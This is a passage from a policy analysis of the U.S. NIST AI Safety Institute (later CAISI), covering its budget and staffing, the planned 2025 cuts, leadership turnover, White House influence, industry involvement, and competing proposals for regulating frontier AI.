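| **Total** | **$454,300** |

At this cost, $10 million supports 22 people. If two or three are support staff, about 19 or 20 specialists remain to cover biology, chemistry, hacking, statistics, software and writing standards, or roughly three for each. The true number could be higher, because junior staff cost less and NIST can borrow people from other agencies.

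The companies were working on a much larger scale. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations. If an AI chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40 percent of that speed and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model at the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. That is nearly 14 times the institute's annual budget. The estimate excludes staff and failed experiments.

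NIST could test models without training them, so it could do useful work with far less money than the companies that train them. A better comparison is the British government's institute, which also tests models. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would put the British budget at around $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That looks too high, because American federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, so the equivalent would be closer to $320 million.

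### Meeting the deadline anyway

Locascio told Congress in May 2024 that NIST was "on target to meet all" of the order's deadlines, and in July it released or started something under nearly every heading. This is good evidence against the idea that NIST had too little money to do the job at all. Even in a building that leaks, a few dozen capable people can write a guideline, read the public comments and revise it.

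NIST left the red-teaming procedure and the benchmarks for dangerous capabilities unfinished, and both needed experiments as well as writing. A trial of biological uplift might have 500 volunteers in each of two groups, the size that gave a clear answer for the hypothetical developers Alder and Birch. If each volunteer cost $2,000 in pay, supervision and materials, the trial would cost $2 million, a fifth of the institute's annual funding. NIST would need several such trials to develop a method that other laboratories could repeat, and then more for chemistry and hacking.

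Lack of money does much less to explain why NIST set no limits on risk. NIST had already decided to leave risk tolerance to each organisation in January 2023, before the order and the cut. Writing down a limit such as "10 percentage points" would have cost almost nothing. NIST lacked both the authority to impose such a number and good evidence for choosing it, and a larger budget could have supplied only the evidence.

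### The cuts planned in February 2025

Locascio left NIST at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, and Kelly announced in early February that she was leaving the AI Safety Institute. President Trump had not yet nominated a new head of NIST, and Axios (2025) reported that the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, could serve only until about August.

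Axios then reported in *Scoop* that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would include 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programme. The administration was targeting workers on probation, typically those in their first year. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that this put the AI Safety Institute in particular danger, because it was new and most of its staff were still on probation.

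On 27 February, eight days after the first reports, sources told Axios (2025) that technical staff, including the institute's employees, might be spared for now. They also said that the institute was still working on the national security risks of frontier models and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

The institute survived. The figure of 497 is the number of dismissals in a reported plan, not the number of people NIST dismissed. Even an abandoned plan could do damage, because it gave AI specialists with offers from private companies good reason to doubt that a government job would last.

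### New names and new directors

When the institute became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also focused it more on national security and foreign AI. It became CAISSI in 2026, and a House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The directors changed even faster. ABC News reported that one was hired in April 2026 and fired within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November. Developing a test and persuading other laboratories to use it can take years, and a team whose director changes every few months will find it hard to stick to a plan.

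Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and the money would help less with safety if the centre could not publish bad results.

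### Proposals for a larger budget

For fiscal 2026, Congress again provided up to $10 million. IFP put the total for the year at about $15 million, including the loan from the technology fund. It estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it. A minimal version, with basic evaluations and standards, would cost $26 million. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 was $27 million, but IFP noted that officials had prepared it before the release of two models that were much better at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

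On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. That was twice the centre's existing appropriation but $7 million less than the president had requested for the first year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. At the illustrative cost of $454,300 per person, $20 million would pay for 44 people and $100 million for 220.

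Obernolte withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum and promised to work on it before the bill went further. On the same day the committee approved bills that would give NIST more work, including a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems and another on documenting AI models.

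Even a larger authorisation would not guarantee NIST more money, because Congress decides each year how much to provide. For fiscal 2024 it had authorised $1.65 billion but appropriated $1.46 billion, including earmarks.

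## Arguments for and against NIST as the author

Companies, campaign groups and politicians from both parties thought NIST was the right body to write safety standards for frontier models. Most of their reasons were good, although many of these supporters also had something to gain. A larger budget would have bought NIST more staff and better experiments, but would not have settled whether it was the right body to write the standards.

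### The case for NIST

In April 2023, six months before the executive order, the AI developer Anthropic asked Congress to spend more on NIST. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) calls measurement "a prerequisite to effective regulation", because a regulator cannot enforce a threshold without a way to tell whether a model has crossed it. NIST had more than a century of experience in building measurement tools. It already ran the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which measures how accurately companies' software recognises faces.

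In a longer memo, Anthropic proposed giving NIST 22 more positions and $15 million more than in 2023. It said this would double NIST's AI staff, which implies that only about 22 people worked on AI there at the time.

Anthropic trains frontier models, so any standards would apply to its own products. It presented more funding for NIST as simpler than other ideas, such as a new federal agency, compulsory requirements or a pause in AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the proposal "doesn't require anything too wild", according to VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*. A developer has an obvious reason to prefer NIST, a laboratory with no power over it, to an agency that could stop a release. But Anthropic also said the funding would complement stronger regulation, and its argument about measurement is sound regardless of who makes it.

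In January 2024 two Republican and two Democratic senators asked for $10 million for the AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* reports that they argued the country setting safety standards would have a market advantage. This argument supports having American standards, but not necessarily strict ones.

In April 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and 87 other organisations wrote to Senate appropriators in support of NIST's budget request, calling the agency "a trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards. The signatories included the AI developers OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, as well as BABL AI, Credo AI and Trustible, which sell audits or compliance tools and would gain customers if standards spread. Universities that signed could hope for research funding. Other signatories included the Machine Intelligence Research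 Institute, which wanted protection against catastrophe, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which defends civil rights.

It is impressive that groups as different as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the defence contractor Palantir trusted NIST. Their agreement was also fairly easy to reach, because paying for a laboratory does not commit anyone to a safety limit. Both could want better measurements, but they would probably have found it much harder to agree on how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

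According to Public Knowledge's *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization*, over 60 universities, companies and non-profits urged Congress to write the institute into law before the session ended in January 2025, but Congress did not. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other groups sent House appropriators a new letter that repeated the line about a trusted and impartial leader. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, but this is weak evidence of their views, since OpenAI published its own call for a stronger centre six weeks later.

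Government Executive (2026) reported in January that Michael Kratsios, the Trump administration's White House science adviser, also saw "a very important role" for NIST and its AI centre. Support from both parties helps an agency survive a change of president, but the parties may still want different standards.

Robusto compared NIST's possible role in AI with the government's role in building the internet, for which the defence research agency DARPA developed the TCP/IP protocols. But companies had a strong reason to adopt those protocols, because a network that didn't use them could not exchange data with the rest, whereas an AI developer can ignore a safety test and still sell its model.

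### Cooperation and the power to punish

NIST's supporters also count its lack of enforcement power as an advantage. In ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023), NIST's adviser Jacob Taylor describes the agency's job as helping industry understand how to manage the risks of its products. Companies may talk more openly to an agency that helps them than to one that enforces rules against them.

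Suppose Birch, the hypothetical developer with the high risk tolerance, discovers that a simple trick makes its model give weapons advice in one attempt in five. Birch might tell NIST, because NIST can only offer advice. If NIST could fine the company or block the release, its lawyers would want it to disclose as little as the law allowed. NIST would then know less about how safeguards fail and would write a worse test. Companies in other industries might also become more guarded with NIST.

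One solution is for NIST to write the standards and another body to enforce them. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point to the European Union's approach to product safety since the 1980s, in which regulations rely on standards for technical details. American aviation separates the roles differently. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not punish them, and the aviation regulator learns from the reports. NIST itself wrote the security requirements for defence contractors and left enforcement to the Department of Defense.

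The separation works only if NIST does not just pass on what companies tell it. Congress could let NIST use Birch's disclosure to design a better test while barring the regulator from using it against Birch. The regulator would still need its own power to demand information, or Birch could protect itself by confessing to NIST first. Even with such a rule, Birch would still have an incentive to argue for an easy test once it knew the test would become law.

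Companies may also fear some powers more than others. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block the release. The company would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI was therefore willing, at least on paper, to accept compulsory testing as long as it kept the final decision on release.

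The proposal would benefit OpenAI in other ways. It would override state laws on the same risks, and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware. OpenAI does want Congress to fund CAISI properly before the tests become compulsory, but if Congress failed to keep up the funding, an overworked testing team would make it easier to release a dangerous model.

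### Outside money and advice

NIST could not write frontier standards without outside help. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the AI Safety Institute's plans to fund outside research. They supported NIST's work but thought the field it was entering was weak. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Representative Foushee's office, quotes their complaint that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from expert criticism. They also warned that developing suitable tests could take years, far longer than the executive order allowed.

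House members wanted NIST to award grants openly and hold recipients to normal scientific standards. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, they were worried about invalid evaluation methods and research that companies kept secret. They also asked for a briefing on how NIST would spend the money.

The letter did not name the groups NIST planned to fund. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a news report from the same month, identified one as the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, citing two anonymous sources. A spokesperson for the committee's chairman said NIST had told staff on 2 November it intended to give grants to two groups without any apparent competition. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. NIST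 responded that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

RAND staff had contributed heavily to the executive order, and earlier that year the think tank had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has put much of its effort into preventing catastrophes. Critics thought RAND's leaders exaggerated the risk of such catastrophes, and some suspected that the movement's ties to AI companies helped those companies distract regulators from existing harms.

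One of the critics, an anonymous source who worked on AI policy at a major technology company, also had an interest in the outcome, because the company might have to follow any standards that came out of the research. RAND's funding is also not evidence that its research was wrong. The committee had a stronger complaint, that one RAND report on biological risks had not gone through academic peer review. NIST could have addressed this complaint by running an open competition, publishing the methods and paying a second team to repeat the most important experiments.

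AI companies could take part more directly. In November 2023 NIST invited organisations to join a consortium that would help the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* describe the consortium as open to anyone who could contribute expertise, products, data or models. Members had to sign a research agreement, and NIST's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), offered places on a first-come, first-served basis.

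More than 200 organisations had joined the consortium by February 2024, according to the Commerce Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. Their work was to include guidelines for red-teaming and for testing what models can do. The membership list from NIST (2024) includes Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, but also Apollo Research and a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. OpenAI, Google and Meta also joined. PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government’s Consortium on Safety* quotes Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, as saying that the institute's work could not be "done in a bubble separate from industry".

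Raimondo was right about that, since few people outside the frontier developers had seen their newest models before release. But a long membership list does not give every member equal influence. A trade union that objects to a proposed test of biological uplift will usually lack the evidence OpenAI has from running one. Accepting members in the order they applied also did nothing to balance the interests represented, which a private standards body has to do.

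The consortium later grew to more than 280 organisations, according to NIST. By 2026 NIST had dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and widened its work to include investment and "economically beneficial adoption". Those are reasonable aims for a body that promotes industry, but they could conflict with a standard that might delay a profitable product.

Other standards writers also depend on industry. Engineers who write standards for boilers or aircraft often work for the manufacturers, because manufacturers have much of the knowledge. NIST also controls the final wording of its guidelines, whereas a consensus committee needs its industry members to agree.

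Publishing drafts and methods gives outsiders a further check. When NIST revised its misuse guideline and dropped the advice to show detailed safety documents to independent people, anyone could see the change by comparing the two drafts. If NIST published a full protocol for measuring uplift, a university could repeat the test and check whether the method made models look safer than they were. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a test that nobody wrote. If developers persuaded NIST to spend three years on watermarks instead of tests for biological weapons risk, every published method could be excellent, but the most important one would be missing.

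Private donations would create another form of dependence. *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, from the think tank Federation of American Scientists, proposes a charity that would raise money for NIST's work, including rapid tests of new AI systems. A similar foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has raised $2.2 billion since 1995, and it took money from Coca-Cola for research on obesity and diet. The National Football League allegedly tried to influence who would carry out a brain disease study it was funding through another foundation.

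The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the foundation name its donors and give them no say over projects. These rules would stop an AI company from choosing its own examiner, but the company could still stop donating after a bad result. The foundation could reduce that risk by collecting several years of donations in advance and limiting how much any one donor gives.

### Political control

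The White House can influence NIST more directly than any company can, because NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce. The Associated Press revealed, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at CAISSI, as CAISI was by then called, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request therefore raised doubts about the centre's independence.

Informal contact between an agency and the White House is not improper in itself, and the president may need technical advice quickly. But Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

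The halt in publication is more troubling because its effect is already visible. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI no longer published reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. CAISSI could have a legitimate reason, such as withholding a result that would help hackers. But without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped publishing as a security precaution or as a favour to a company.

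NIST has continued to publish guidance, including its November draft on measuring uplift. Political pressure can affect guidance too, as when the White House told NIST which subjects to remove from the AI RMF. But readers can see a change to a published guideline and argue against it, whereas they may never learn that NIST ran a test if it withholds the result.

The Department of Commerce has also weakened a general protection for its scientists. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, reported that the department had removed the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The change followed a Census Bureau report tied to a think tank aligned with President Trump. The removal does not prove that anyone interfered with AI tests, but it makes it harder for a NIST scientist to cite a written rule when a political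 appointee asks for a different conclusion.

Closer ties to the White House could plausibly bring CAISSI more prominence and money, because a president is more likely to fund an office whose work he uses. But for a standard to work, companies, courts and the public must also accept that the tests were fair, and secret results would not persuade them.

Congress could keep some of the benefit by requiring CAISI to publish each evaluation within, say, 90 days, with only dangerous details removed. The law could also require the director to explain any decision to withhold a whole report, in writing, to the committees that oversee NIST. The president could still replace the director, but withholding a result would mean breaking the law or explaining the decision to Congress.

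ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed the more drastic step of moving the institute out of the Department of Commerce and making it an independent regulator that sets and enforces standards. This would make the tests more independent of the Secretary of Commerce, but it would bring back the problem of asking companies to confide in the body that punishes them.

### Other ways to divide the work

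Several proposals from 2023 and 2024 would have given frontier AI a regulator. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues recommended that many groups write the standards together and that a regulator then enforce them. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers. In April 2024 four senators led by Mitt Romney, a Republican, offered Congress four options for a regulator. The United States could also have regulated frontier AI as it does cars, for which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both writes and enforces safety standards.

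| Design | Who writes the standards? | Who enforces them? | What would it have needed from NIST? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing body | Not specified | The licensing body, possibly with state attorneys general | Tests and definitions precise enough to decide who gets a licence |
| Multi-party standard-setting | Developers, academics, safety and ethics experts, and consumer representatives | A regulator, through fines or licences | Ways to measure dangerous abilities, and help in bringing the parties together |
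| Romney group's Commerce option | Probably NIST | Probably the Bureau of Industry and Security | Most of the technical text |
| Romney group's other options | An interagency body, the Department of Energy or a new agency | The same body | Test methods and perhaps borrowed staff |
| Car-safety model | One specialised agency | The same agency | Research on measurement, with no role in setting limits |

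Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal was strong on enforcement. Under the outline from Senator Blumenthal's office, developers of models such as GPT-4 would have had to register, and the oversight body could have audited companies seeking licences. Its staff would have faced strict conflict-of-interest rules.

The conditions for a licence were much looser. A developer had to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, handling data and reporting incidents. Birch already has a risk programme and tests its models, so it might well have qualified with its limit of 30 percentage points. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* supports the plan but notes that a law would need specific criteria for which systems require a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also saw a need for definitions before developers could be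 licensed.

The two senators specified which models they meant in a later bill. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations for evaluation. It would fine developers $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. The fine alone might not be enough, since a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day.

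Anderljung and colleagues focused more on how standards develop. In their proposal, developers would first try out safety practices with academics and civil society. The practices that worked could become standards and eventually legal requirements. To enforce these requirements, they considered having a regulator punish violations afterwards or requiring developers to obtain a licence beforehand, but they recommended licences only for the riskiest activities. They did not choose an agency, and mentioned NIST's AI RMF only as an early effort.

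This order of events suits NIST, which is good at bringing people together and turning experience into written methods. It also gives developers an advantage, because the first practices considered would be their own. Of the paper's 24 authors, eight were affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, although not every author endorsed every claim. Anderljung and colleagues recognized the danger that industry would capture its regulator, and suggested involving a wide range of groups, relying on independent experts, and making officials wait before taking industry jobs.

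The Romney group was the most explicit about NIST's possible role. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces the plan, under which developers would notify the regulator before training a frontier model and obtain a licence before releasing it. The regulator might license a low-risk model for open release but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. It would consider only whether the model had "sufficient safeguards" against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

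One of its four options was for the Department of Commerce to use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security. NIST could have written the tests while the bureau issued licences and punished violations. This would have preserved some of NIST's cooperation with companies, but both agencies would have answered to the same Secretary. The Department of Energy had more experience with weapons and classified information, which would have helped with the tests but might have made the standards less open.

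The senators presented the plan as a starting point and asked for public comments by 17 May (Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). In the bill they introduced that December, they chose a new AI Safety Review Office within the Department of Commerce (Senator Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The session ended weeks later, and the bill did not become law.

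The car-safety model has the simplest chain of command because one agency both sets and enforces the standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles comply, and the agency can order a recall if a vehicle does not. An agency that does both jobs can learn from the violations it finds and correct a weak test without waiting for another agency.

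Such an agency for AI would have needed years to build up the measurement expertise that NIST already had. Its head would still have been a political appointee, like the head of the car-safety agency. Recalls would also have worked badly for open-weight models once people had downloaded them, so the agency would have had to test at least those models before release. In 2023 it would have had no better test of biological uplift than NIST did.
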